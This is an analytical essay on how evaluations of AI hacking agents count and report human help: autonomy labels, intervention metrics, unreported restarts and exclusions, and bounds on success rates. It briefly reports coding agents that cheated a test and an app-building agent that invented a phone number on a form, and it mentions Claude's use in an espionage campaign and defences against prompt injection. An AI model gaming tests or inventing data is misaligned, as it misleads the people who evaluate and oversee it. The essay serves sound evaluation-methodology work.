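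This approach makes sense because a company that buys a penetration test cares about which vulnerabilities it learns of, and flag-based tests miss many of them. One of the three applications came from the XBOW benchmark, where the only goal is to capture a single flag, but it contained 20 vulnerabilities. Conde and colleagues also record running time and cost, because agents with equal scores may differ greatly in both. For the same reason, a buyer would want to know how much of an operator's time each agent takes.

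### What an autonomy label describes

Researchers who review this field often sort systems by autonomy. Henke uses a yes-or-no column for "high autonomy" and marks 11 of 15 systems "yes", including AutoPentest. One of the others is CAI, an open-source hacking agent. Lin and colleagues classify CAI as semi-autonomous, alongside PentestGPT, and exclude it from their comparison for that reason.

Both labels may be defensible, because many systems can work either alone or with a person. But the label describes what the software can do, not what people did in the test that produced a published score. Henke argues that AutoPentest is comparable to the most autonomous systems because users can switch off the command review. That is true of the program, but its published scores come from runs with the review switched on.

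An autonomy label can also leave out help given before a run. Henke labels a system called HPTSA highly autonomous but notes that its developers gave the agents an official description of each vulnerability. The agents may have needed nobody during the run, but the descriptions left them much less to find.

Kapoor and colleagues use finer categories, but these are still hard to apply. They classify the human role in ten long evaluations of AI agents, none of them a hacking test. People only set things up in five, monitored the agent in two, collaborated with it in two, and had a mixed role in one. The paper's table lists Claude Plays Pokémon, in which a model played a video game on a livestream, as "setup-only", but the paper elsewhere describes it as a task with human intervention.

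A count of "autonomous" systems is weak evidence about what operators did if careful reviewers can describe one well-known project in two ways. Reviewers also can't classify help that the original researchers never mentioned. The count mostly shows how many developers present their systems as autonomous, which is useful but doesn't establish that nobody stepped in.

### Why silence is not zero

If a paper doesn't mention interventions, there may have been none, either because nobody was present or because somebody watched and did nothing. Alternatively, somebody may have restarted a server and thought it too trivial to mention, or several people may have helped without keeping a record.

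In an invented example, 50 of 100 studies involved some intervention, and 30 of those 50 mention it. Of the 50 without any intervention, 10 state that nobody intervened and 40 don't address the question. Somebody therefore intervened in 20 of the 60 studies that don't mention intervention either way, or one in three. Nobody knows the real proportions. The fraction would be smaller if more researchers disclosed their interventions and larger if fewer did, but it would be zero only if all of them did.

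The studies above suggest that disclosure is far from complete, even when researchers try to be open. Readers can work out the number of restarts in AutoPentest only from its costs, and the approvals in the ARTEMIS study appear in a single sentence about limitations. Nothing is concealed in either paper, but slightly shorter versions would have left these details out.

Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem across what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task and researchers study its behaviour closely. Almost every published example they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability. They don't say how many lacked the record of interventions, so their survey can't supply the proportion missing from the example. Still,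 gaps in basic reporting are common even in evaluations that openly allow people to help.

The survey also gives a reason to think the omitted help can be important. In one project, researchers asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed without human help and produced solutions that cheated the test, but one succeeded with human guidance.

Most benchmarks arguably leave little room for human steering. A script starts hundreds of tasks, the agents work in parallel and a program checks the answers. Kapoor and colleagues note that fixing obstacles by hand is impractical across hundreds of tasks. It is unlikely that anyone read all 165 of VulnBot's runs as they happened and slipped in hints. When a study of this kind doesn't mention steering, there was most likely none.

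When a paper on a scripted benchmark doesn't mention human intervention, that is decent evidence that nobody gave hints, but poor evidence about whether researchers restarted or excluded runs. A person can do either in bulk without reading anything, for example by using one command to rerun every task that ended in an error. *Accelerate Bench* ran its tasks automatically and still ended up with 414 unscored runs.

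Long tests on cyber ranges involve few runs, each lasting long enough for a person to notice trouble and act. The published summary of AISI's multi-step study uses the word "operator" only once, to say that a larger token budget improves results without requiring technical sophistication from the person using the model. That mention doesn't show whether anyone intervened during the runs. Such runs can also go largely unwatched, as in AISI's July 2026 incident, when a faulty prompt went unnoticed for days.

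In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a real espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude to do most of the work, and estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. This estimate is a poor benchmark for how much help an agent needs, because it comes from an intrusion rather than a test and covers only the important decisions, leaving out any small repairs and restarts. Attackers may also make some decisions themselves, even ones the agent could handle, because a mistake could expose them.

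## Ways of counting human intervention

An operator who restarts a crashed web server could record this as one repair, five commands or nine minutes of work. All three would be accurate, but they would give readers very different ideas of how much the agent depended on people.

The agent in this run takes 120 actions over two hours and succeeds. The operator intervenes four times, using ten commands or messages, which brings the run to 130 steps.

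| After agent action | What the operator does | Commands or messages | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Repair: restarts the crashed web server | 5 | 9 |
| 54 | Correction: adds a missing quotation mark and runs the command | 1 | 1 |
| 86 | Repair: reconnects the network and tells the agent that the connection had dropped | 3 | 4 |
| 110 | Steering: mentions the nightly backup script | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 interventions | 10 | 15 |

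These are the results under each measure, treating the run as a complete test of one task:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events per run | Interventions ÷ runs | 4 |
| Events per 100 steps | 100 × interventions ÷ all steps | 3.1 |
| Person-minutes | Sum of the minutes spent on each intervention | 15 |
| Human share of steps | Human steps ÷ (human steps + agent steps) | 7.7% |
| Mean position | Average of (step number ÷ all steps) over the human steps | 0.46 |
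| Handback rate | Interventions followed by at least one agent action ÷ interventions | 100% |
| Interventions on completed tasks | Sum of interventions over the successful runs | 4 |
| Share completed with at most *k* interventions | Successful runs with *k* or fewer interventions ÷ all runs | 0% for *k* = 0 to 3, then 100% |

### Events and steps

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, gives formulas for interventions per run and per step. It treats both rates as safety measures because they show how often a supervisor has to step in with an approval, a rollback or another correction.

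The average number of interventions per run is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how they were distributed. Ten interventions in ten runs could mean one in each, or all ten in a single run that went badly wrong. Longer runs also tend to have more interventions because there is more time for something to break.

Dividing interventions by the number of steps corrects for the length of a run, but what counts as a step varies between systems. Lovelace and colleagues count reasoning cycles for the older PentestGPT and planning decisions for the newer one, and warn that the two can't be compared. On Bob, the older system took 32 steps and the newer one averaged 9.3, so one intervention would be about 3 per 100 steps for the older system and 11 per 100 for the newer one. Wasted steps also lower the rate. If the agent in the invented run had made another 130 useless password guesses, its rate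 would have halved with the same amount of help.

The human share of steps reflects how much people did each time they stepped in. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, calls this share the "human intervention rate" and cautions that a higher rate means more involvement, not better performance. *Defining AI Agents* uses the same name for the number of interventions per run. The invented run therefore has a human intervention rate of 7.7% or 4, depending on which paper's definition the tester uses.

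Guo and colleagues define "intervention intensity" in two ways within one paper. An equation gives it as human steps divided by agent steps, but a table caption describes it as the percentage of all actions that people took. On their standard web tasks, people averaged 1.6 steps and the agent 7.1, which gives 23% by the equation and 18% by the caption. The published figure is 21.63%, closer to the equation. The gap grows as people take a larger share of the steps. If they take half, the equation gives 100% and the caption 50%.

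Both versions give every human step equal weight. In the invented run, the operator's hint about the backup script may well have decided the result, but it took one message, so removing it would lower the human share only from 7.7% to 7.0%. Removing the first repair instead would lower it to 4.0%.

### Time spent helping and time spent watching

Person-minutes are useful for estimating costs, and they don't depend on how anyone divides work into steps. But readers can learn little from them about what the help contained. The hint accounts for one of the 15 minutes in the invented run, and it might have taken ten seconds to give.

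Counting only the time an operator spends acting can also leave out most of their working time. In Guo and colleagues' standard tasks, people acted for an average of 23.9 seconds out of 117, but they had to watch the agent the rest of the time to know when to step in. An operator who sat through the whole invented run spent two hours on it, not 15 minutes. A test should report both the time spent acting and the total time including watching, because a company could assign one person to ten agents that rarely need help, but not to ten that someone has to watch constantly.

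Some published times exclude the operator's work. For the older PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues timed the model from when it received a command's output until it finished reasoning about it. Their figure of 155.8 minutes for Bob therefore leaves out the time a person spent running the commands and returning the output. They acknowledge this, and the omission doesn't weaken their finding that the newer system was faster, because its total time was still much shorter. But readers can't use the figure to estimate how much human labour the older system needs.

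### When help came and who finished the job

Guo and colleagues also measure when people step in. They number every step in a run, divide each human step's number by the total number of steps, and average the results. In the invented run, the operator's steps are numbers 26 to 30, 60, 93 to 95 and 120. These numbers average 60.2, and dividing by the run's 130 steps gives 0.46.

That average suggests help around the middle of the run, but the hint came at 0.92. The five commands of the first repair lower the average. Weighting each intervention equally, and using the midpoint of each repair, would give 0.58. An operator who helped only at the beginning and the end could also produce an average near the middle. With so few interventions, listing every position is better than averaging them.

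An intervention's position in a run also depends on whether testers count steps or hours. The agent in the App Store experiment built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple's decision. Any help with the building would fall within the first 0.4% of the run by time, even if it came when the agent had almost finished the difficult work.

The handback rate measures how often the agent resumed work after someone stepped in. Guo and colleagues used it, with three other measures, to sort their participants into four groups. One group stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. Another stepped in earlier and consistently returned control. A count of interventions could make these very different kinds of help look the same.

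However, one agent action is enough for an intervention to count as handed back. An operator could break into the target, gain root access and let the agent print the flag, and the handback rate would still be 100%. The rate is also undefined for a run without interventions, so testers shouldn't record it as 0%.

### Help across a set of tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures for a whole set of tasks. They study office and web agents that might obey malicious instructions hidden in an email or a web page. A simple defence is to have a person approve every action with real consequences. Their system instead labels data as trusted or untrusted and requests approval only when an action breaks a fixed rule about how the agent may use that data.

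The first measure adds up the interventions on tasks that the agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the simple agent needed 48.2 approvals on average across the test. Adding the labels cut this to 32.4 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a person would probably notice that the agent was making no progress and stop approving its actions. This is reasonable for counting approvals, but in a hacking test it would hide much of the human intervention, since operators may spend hours on runs that fail anyway. If the agent in the invented run had failed at the end, its four interventions would not have been counted.

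An agent can also lower its total by completing fewer tasks. With the o4-mini model, Kolluri and colleagues' system had a total of 19.2, against 36.8 for the best earlier one, but it completed 73.2% of the tasks instead of 75.7%. The difference in completion rates is much too small to explain why the total fell by nearly half. When agents' completion rates differ more, dividing the total by the number of completed tasks would make the comparison fairer.

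Fewer interventions don't always mean less human responsibility. If an email lists ten jobs, a person can approve each one separately, or declare the whole email trustworthy and let the agent do all ten. The second option reduces the count from ten to one, but a mistaken approval then affects every job.

The second measure is the share of tasks completed with at most *k* interventions, written TCR@*k*:

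TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without help. With no limit on interventions, the measure is the ordinary success rate. With o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues' system completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, and the simple agent completed 24.3%. Unlike an average, a plot of the results for every limit *k* shows whether an agent usually needs one intervention or many.

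TCR@*k* is probably the most useful single measure for a hacking test, because it relates success to the amount of help and keeps failed runs in the denominator. Its main weakness is that it counts a restarted server and a leaked password equally. Testers could also publish a version that counts only steering, under which the invented run would qualify from *k* = 1 instead of *k* = 4.

TCR@0 can also differ from the success rate the agent would have had with nobody available to help. If an operator gives an unnecessary hint in the first five minutes, the run is removed from TCR@0 even if the agent would have succeeded anyway. Kolluri and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed rule to determine when the agent needs approval. Nobody gave these approvals. The researchers counted the actions that would have required one and assumed that a person would say yes.

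### Help measured in bits

None of these measures captures how much an operator tells the agent. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by estimating how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for an agent to complete a task.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the agent would have chosen the right option with probability *p*, telling it which one is right supplies

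−log₂ *p* bits

Suppose the agent in the invented run has eight files left to examine and is equally likely to try each. A hint that names the backup script gives it −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of information. The same hint gives 1 bit if the agent already had a 50% chance of choosing the script, and about 10 bits if the chance was one in a thousand.

This matches the intuition that a surprising hint helps more than an obvious one. But an operator in a live test rarely knows how likely the agent was to find the answer unaided. A silent repair also supplies no bits about the solution, even though the run might have ended without it. Bits are therefore a reasonable way to compare hints, but they don't replace counting interventions.

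### AutoPentester: 15 interactions in 11 steps

One of the most detailed counts of human intervention in a hacking test comes from Ginige and colleagues, who compared AutoPentester with the older PentestGPT. They define "human interaction" as the number of steps that require human intervention, and they list three kinds: running a command and reporting the result, correcting or completing a command, and describing visual output in words. They ran each system three times on each of ten HackTheBox machines. Two authors independently counted the interactions from the logs and compared their results.

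PentestGPT averaged 15.36 interactions per machine and AutoPentester 1.13. But PentestGPT averaged 11.23 steps, and there can't be more interactions than steps if an interaction is a step that needs help. PentestGPT also had more interactions than steps on nine of the ten machines, and on four extra virtual machines (three that the researchers built and one ready-made) it averaged 18.17 interactions in 11.67 steps.

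The published figures suggest an explanation. Ginige and colleagues also report how many incomplete commands each system wrote, and on six of the ten HackTheBox machines PentestGPT's interactions equal its steps plus its incomplete commands:

| Machine | Steps | Incomplete commands | Sum | Reported interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lame | 12.67 | 1.00 | 13.67 | 13.67 |
| Bashed | 6.67 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
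| Active | 12.67 | 5.00 | 17.67 | 17.67 |
| Sau | 14.67 | 3.67 | 18.34 | 18.33 |
| Topology | 12.67 | 3.33 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Jupiter | 9.00 | 8.67 | 17.67 | 17.67 |
| Pilgrimage | 13.00 | 9.67 | 22.67 | 21.00 |
| Authority | 12.67 | 8.00 | 20.67 | 19.67 |
| Ambassador | 9.33 | 1.00 | 10.33 | 8.67 |
| Jarvis | 9.00 | 3.67 | 12.67 | 11.00 |

The sum also matches on three of the four extra machines, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The authors probably counted one interaction each time a person carried out a step and another each time that person had to fix a command, so a step with an incomplete command would count twice. The remaining mismatches may come from steps that didn't need a person, but the paper doesn't explain them.

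If this is right, most of PentestGPT's 15.36 interactions were relays, which it needs because it can't run commands itself. The gap between the systems shows that PentestGPT's users have more typing to do, but it is much weaker evidence that PentestGPT needs more expert guidance. The number of incomplete commands is a better measure of that need, and it averaged 4.46 for PentestGPT and 0.13 for AutoPentester. Even these were often simple slips, such as leaving a placeholder where the target's address should go.

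AutoPentester's average also hides wide variation across machines. It needed no interactions on four machines but averaged five on Topology, which accounts for 44% of its total. When AutoPentester detects that it is repeating itself, its operator can type a general instruction. That would be steering, which isn't among the three listed kinds of interaction, so it's unclear whether the count would include it. Ginige and colleagues published their logs, so other researchers could recount the interactions and sort them by kind.

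### Zeros and requests for help

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) counts interactions and interventions separately for six systems on seven types of hacking task. GPT-4 and an agent called AutoAttacker both completed every subtask in attacks against Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many company networks. Each took 15 interactions, but GPT-4 needed no interventions and AutoAttacker needed 20, a difference that completion results alone would not show.

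The same study also lists zero interventions for all six systems on man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly intercepts traffic between two machines. All six failed these tasks completely. The table lists zero interactions too, although Huang and colleagues describe several things the models tried. These zeros may mean that nobody counted, or that nobody thought the runs were worth rescuing. They don't show autonomy, so testers should always publish intervention counts alongside success rates.

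*AIPC* (2026), a study of agents that prepare AI models to run on Qualcomm chips, defines manual interventions as points where a person has to correct something. But it reports how often the agent asked a person to make a decision or to confirm that it had finished or failed. An agent's score would therefore get worse if it asked for needless confirmation, but not if it made a serious mistake without noticing.

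### The App Store: five interventions or one

The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues involved no hacking, but it is a useful test of how to count interventions because they explain each one. Their agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual Mac and accounts, made a breathing exercise app that Apple accepted.

The agent needed five interventions, but the researchers count only one against it, for the misplaced credentials. In an essay on the experiment, Kapoor and colleagues say the other four were logging in to the Apple developer account, approving a security prompt that Apple prevents software from clicking, restarting the harness after a crash and giving permission to publish. The appendix to their paper attributes the same four to three causes and doesn't mention the login separately, so even with only five interventions, it isn't obvious where one ends and the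 next begins.

The one avoidable intervention is the relevant total for judging how good the agent is, but someone who wants to leave an agent alone for ten days needs to know about all five interventions, because the run could have stalled each time. Neither total includes the roughly eight hours of human work spent setting up the computer, accounts and logging before the run, which the researchers report separately.

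The split between one and five depends partly on the researchers' judgement that the infrastructure caused the crash. An agent can also crash its own harness, for instance by using too much memory. If the researchers had attributed the crash to the agent, the number of avoidable interventions would have doubled.

The credentials are also hard to classify. A team member suggested reusing them and resolving the security prompt. The agent never logged in that way, but the suggestion prompted the search in which it found a key that let it check the app's status without logging in. Counting this as one intervention doesn't show how much the person and the agent each contributed.

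The agent's other mistake, the invented phone number, doesn't appear in the count. Nobody noticed it until a later review of the logs, and Apple approved the app anyway. If the agent had asked for a number, the count would have been six instead of five, so inventing one made the agent look more autonomous.

The warning that avoidable help would count against the agent may have encouraged it to invent a phone number, but the researchers say it's hard to be sure, and one run isn't enough to tell. The agent was free to hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs, and it had asked for help with the credentials, so the warning didn't stop it from asking for all help. It also had no way of knowing a real phone number, so the researchers might well have treated a request for one as unavoidable. The agent may have misunderstood the rule or filled in the form without considering it.

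An experiment could test this by giving two groups of agents the same task and telling only one group that requests count against them. Until then, testers should be careful about rewarding low counts, because a hacking agent that guesses which machines are in scope instead of asking could attack the wrong one. *HAS-Bench* suggests a better incentive by scoring whether an agent's requests for authorisation come at sensible moments. An agent loses credit for asking about trivial actions but not for asking when it should.

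### Ten runs without an intervention

A tester who completes ten runs without an intervention might conclude that the agent doesn't need help. But if a share *p* of all runs would need help, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for side effects in small medical trials. With ten runs, it gives

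1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

Ten runs without human intervention are compatible with an agent that needs help in about 26% of runs. With three such runs, a common number in hacking tests, the upper bound on that rate is 63%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 runs without intervention.

A popular shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of runs, gives 30% for ten runs, which is a little too high. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends the shortcut only for samples larger than 30. The guide also advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report of none. The same advice applies here, because the formula assumes that testers recorded every intervention. It also assumes that the runs were independent, so ten runs on the same server in one quiet afternoon provide less evidence than ten spread over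 a month.

The formula doesn't apply when the protocol bars people from intervening, as in VulnBot's automatic mode. The count is then zero by design, so it doesn't show how many failed runs could have succeeded with human help.

### Whether two people count the same events

Counts are more trustworthy if two people independently find the same interventions in a transcript. But the percentage of steps on which they agree can be misleading. Interventions are rare, so two careless coders who mark almost nothing would still agree on most steps. For example, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would step in, and found that always predicting "no intervention" was right 85.3% of the time.

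Suppose two coders look for steering in the 130 steps of the invented run. Both mark the hint at step 120. One also marks the corrected command at step 60, because the agent no longer had to work out the error itself. The other also marks the message at step 95, because the agent learned from it that the silence came from a dropped connection and not a firewall. The coders agree on 128 of the 130 steps, or 98.5%, and each reports two cases of steering, but they agree on only one of the three steps that either marked.

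Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had marked the same number of steps at random. Each coder marked 2 of 130 steps, so

*p*ₑ = (2/130)² + (128/130)² ≈ 0.970

and kappa is (0.985 − 0.970) / (1 − 0.970), or about 0.49 before rounding the inputs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.49 is a much more sobering result than 98.5%. With so few events, one changed label can move kappa a long way, so testers should also publish the disputed cases.

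Ginige and colleagues used two independent counters, which is better than relying on one. They describe cross-checking and averages, but not how often the two counters initially disagreed. The cross-checking may have corrected counting errors, but it evidently didn't resolve the mismatch between the definition and the numbers. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that independent scoring would strengthen future evaluations. They require direct evidence from the transcript to mark a subtask complete, and find it harder to judge whether two actions belong to the same broader approach.

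Agreement is also likely to vary by kind of intervention. Two coders will nearly always agree that someone restarted a server, but they may disagree about whether a remark contained a hint. A single kappa for all interventions could therefore be high because repairs are easy to recognise, even if the coders disagree about steering, which matters most for judging the agent's skill. Testers should calculate agreement separately for steering, using coders who know the solution well enough to recognise a neutral-sounding hint.

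## How unreported interventions change a success rate

Testers can estimate how much restarts, hints and exclusions each change a success rate if they first decide what the rate is meant to measure.

### Three meanings of one percentage

Success without help is the share of tasks that an agent completes on its first attempt without human intervention. It supports claims about unattended use, such as that a criminal could use the agent to attack a hundred company networks without supervising it.

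A success rate achieved with a stated amount of human help measures what a person and an agent can do together. AutoPenBench's 64% success rate with a human guide, for example, supports claims about what such a pair can do only if the person can give similar help.

A ceiling is the best result an agent can get when someone removes incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues count refusals by the model's provider, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure failures as incidental. They think ceilings are useful as early warnings, because a capability that appears only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. A ceiling supports the claim that an agent can do something, but not that it usually will. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go if the agent's chance of success is low.

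Reading a ceiling as success without help makes an agent look more reliable than it is. The opposite mistake makes it look less dangerous.

### Restarts after failure

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the operator restarts it after each failure, up to *r* times. This amounts to best-of-*k* scoring with *k* = *r* + 1, so if the attempts are independent, the agent's chance of success is

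1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r*+1)

Researchers who score the best of three runs normally say so, whereas an operator who restarts a failed run may not write it down.

| Success on one attempt | With one restart | With two restarts | Gain from two restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 9 points |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 29 points |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 38 points |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 10 points |

If an agent's chance of success on each attempt is *p* = 0.2, two unreported restarts more than double its apparent success rate. The increase in percentage points is small for very weak agents, which usually fail the extra attempts too, and for very strong ones, which seldom need them.

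If the tester publishes the total number of runs, readers can calculate the success rate per run by dividing successes by runs. Under this policy, an agent with *p* = 0.2 averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 runs and 0.488 successes per task, and 0.488 / 2.44 is 20%.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering tasks, retries a run only if the infrastructure failed. Trashchenkov writes that retrying the agent's own failures would turn the benchmark into a "best-of-N search". Each result records how many attempts it took and why the earlier ones failed, and the scores appear both with and without the infrastructure retries.

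### When attempts are not independent

The restart formula works for a single task. It usually overestimates the success rate when *p* is an average over many tasks, because agents tend to fail the harder tasks on every attempt.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, so it succeeds on 50% of first attempts. If each failed task is restarted once, the formula gives a success rate of 75%, but the true figure is 59%. This is because nine in ten of the tasks that fail the first time are hard ones, on which a second attempt has only a 10% chance. Dividing successes by runs no longer recovers the first-attempt rate either. The agent makes 1.5 runs and has 0.59 successes per task, which gives 39% instead of 50%. Testers therefore need to publish the outcomes of first attempts, not just the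 number of runs.

Huang used four recorded runs on each of 500 software tasks to calculate how often one coding agent would succeed if it could restart. The calculated success rate rose from 59.7% with one attempt to 66.1% with two, 68.5% with three and 70.0% with four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 59.7% chance of success, the rate with four attempts would be 97%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty, and are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is never higher than the formula's result. An agent that averages 20% per attempt could therefore score from 20% to 49% with two restarts. It would stay at 20% if it always solved the same fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest.

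Some agents come close to that extreme. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small coding model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Altered versions of the agent then tried each of those tasks eight more times, and 76 remained unsolved. Some of those 76 may still have been solvable, since an agent with a 10% chance at a task fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.

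Restarts can also help more when earlier attempts make later ones easier. If the operator doesn't reset the target, a later attempt may find an account or a script left over from an earlier one. Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success, but leftovers raise the chance to 50% for each of the next two. Success with two restarts is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 80%, compared with 49% if every attempt had a 20% chance. Rewriting an unclear prompt between attempts could have a similar effect. The rule in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the odds on a task stay the same.

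### One nudge past a hard point

A long attack may have several points at which an agent can get stuck, such as finding the right web page, getting an exploit to work and noticing a reused password. If there are four such points and the agent passes each with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

If a hint takes the agent past one of the four points, it has to pass only three on its own, and its success rate rises to 0.7³, or about 34%. In general, if the agent would pass a point with probability *q*, a hint that guarantees it passes multiplies the success rate by 1/*q*, so hints at harder points raise the rate more. For example, an agent that passes three points with probability 0.9 each and the fourth with probability 0.1 succeeds 7% of the time. A hint at one of the easy points raises this to 8%, and a hint at the hard one raises it to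 73%.

The 34% figure assumes that the operator chooses the point in advance. An operator watching a live run can wait and give the hint wherever the agent first gets stuck. The agent then succeeds if it gets stuck at most once:

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 ≈ 65%

A well-timed, one-sentence hint in each run therefore raises the success rate from 24% to 65%. Real hints don't always work, but a hint that works only half the time still raises the rate to 45%.

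### Excluded runs

Suppose a tester starts *N* runs, records *S* successes and excludes *E* runs without replacing them. The reported rate is *S*/(*N* − *E*). If the excluded runs had continued to the end, all of them might have failed or all might have succeeded, so the rate would have been between

*S*/*N* and (*S* + *E*)/*N*

The reported rate always falls within this range. It is correct only if the excluded runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

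The width of the range is *E*/*N*, the share of runs excluded. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, 11 of 2,073 planned runs in one set of experiments have no score, so the range is about half a percentage point wide. In an analysis of how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues set aside roughly 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors, so the range for a success rate calculated from the remaining runs would be about 27 points wide.

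Readers can't calculate the range without knowing *E*. Lovelace and colleagues report 17 successes in 17 admitted runs of the newer PentestGPT. If they excluded three runs, the lower end of the range is 17/20, or 85%. If they excluded 17, it is 50%.

Researchers handle unscored runs in several ways. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, counts system errors as failures, which gives the lower end of the range. *Async-RBench* states how many tasks and runs an incomplete average includes, and never replaces a missing score with zero. *From Evidence to Action* leaves unscored runs out of some analyses and counts them as failures in another. Any of these methods is fine if the tester also publishes how many runs were excluded.

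Replacing excluded runs removes the gap in the data, but it can still raise the score if testers look for faults only after failures. Suppose they discard a share *f* of all failed runs, keep every success, and rerun each discarded attempt until they get a result they keep. The reported rate becomes

*p* / (1 − *f*(1 − *p*))

With a true rate of 50%, discarding one failure in five raises the reported rate to 56%.

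### Twenty tasks and six success rates

In this invented test, an agent makes one first attempt at each of 20 tasks:

- 5 tasks end in untouched successes.
- 3 end in success after a hint.
- 2 end in success after the operator abandons the first attempt and restarts.
- 4 have no result, because the tester excluded the run.
- 6 end in failure, with no intervention.

The tester could report any of these rates without inventing a number:

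| What counts as a success | Out of all 20 tasks | Out of the 16 scored tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched successes only | 5/20 = 25% | 5/16 = 31% |
| Untouched successes and restarts | 7/20 = 35% | 7/16 = 44% |
| All successes | 10/20 = 50% | 10/16 = 62.5% |

The highest rate is two and a half times the lowest. Someone who reads only "the agent solved 62.5% of tasks" would have no reason to suspect that it solved only 25% without human help.

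Without help, though, the agent might have scored higher than 25%. The three runs that received hints might have found the answer a few minutes later, the two abandoned attempts might have recovered, and the four excluded runs might have succeeded on working machines. The success rate without help would be 5/20 (25%) if all nine had failed and 14/20 (70%) if all nine had succeeded. Because the operator intervened, we can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

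Knowing when the interventions happened can narrow this range. If both restarts came after the agent had used up its budget, those first attempts had failed, and the upper end falls to 60%. If all three hints also came after the agent had given up, the upper end falls to 45%. The only remaining uncertainty would then come from the four excluded runs.

A larger test wouldn't narrow the range of possible success rates without help. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides the uncertainty in an average score into differences between tasks and random variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce the second source of uncertainty, and more tasks reduce both. But if operators intervened in the same proportions across 2,000 tasks, the success rate without help could still be anywhere from 25% to 70%.

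### How clinical trials handle rescue treatment

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or need another one. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever happened afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only patients who completed the trial without major departures from its rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomised trials, notes that researchers widely recommend intention-to-treat. Patients who drop out are unlikely to be typical, so leaving them out can bias the result.

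In the invented test, keeping all 20 tasks in the denominator is the equivalent of an intention-to-treat analysis. A per-protocol analysis would drop the nine tasks with a hint, a restart or an exclusion, leaving 5 successes out of 11, or 45%. That figure would probably overstate how well the agent does alone on the full set, because operators tend to step in when an agent is struggling, so the remaining tasks are likely to be easier.

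The choice of patients doesn't settle how to count the help itself. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, describe five ways to handle events such as rescue treatment, the extra medicine that doctors give when a patient gets worse. *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* applies the same five to a disease that weakens the muscles. They carry over to the 20 tasks fairly well:

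| Strategy | How it would treat an operator's help | Result on the 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final outcome, with or without help | 50% to 70%, depending on the four excluded runs |
| Composite | Count any task with help or an exclusion as a failure | 25% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what would have happened without help or faults | 25% to 70% |
| While on treatment | Score only the progress made before help began | Requires subtask scores |
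| Principal stratum | Score only tasks on which the agent would never need help | Unknown, because nobody can identify all of these tasks |

Kahan and colleagues point out that the hypothetical strategy depends on assumptions that the trial's data can't test. The composite strategy requires fewer assumptions, but they advise against it when the event can affect only one group. A comparison of the two PentestGPT systems would have this problem, because a person types every command for the older one. That system would score zero if any human act counted as failure, so the testers would have to count only particular kinds of help, such as steering, as failure.

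Intention-to-treat analysis matters in medicine mainly because it preserves the random assignment of patients to groups, so the parallel applies less well to a test of a single agent, which has no groups. It applies better when two agents attempt the same tasks, because excluding different tasks for each agent makes the comparison less fair.

A study's label for its analysis can also be wrong. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials in four leading medical journals, found 17 that claimed to use intention-to-treat but excluded patients who hadn't followed the protocol. Labels such as "fully autonomous" need checking for the same reason.

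### "The operator only fixed the infrastructure"

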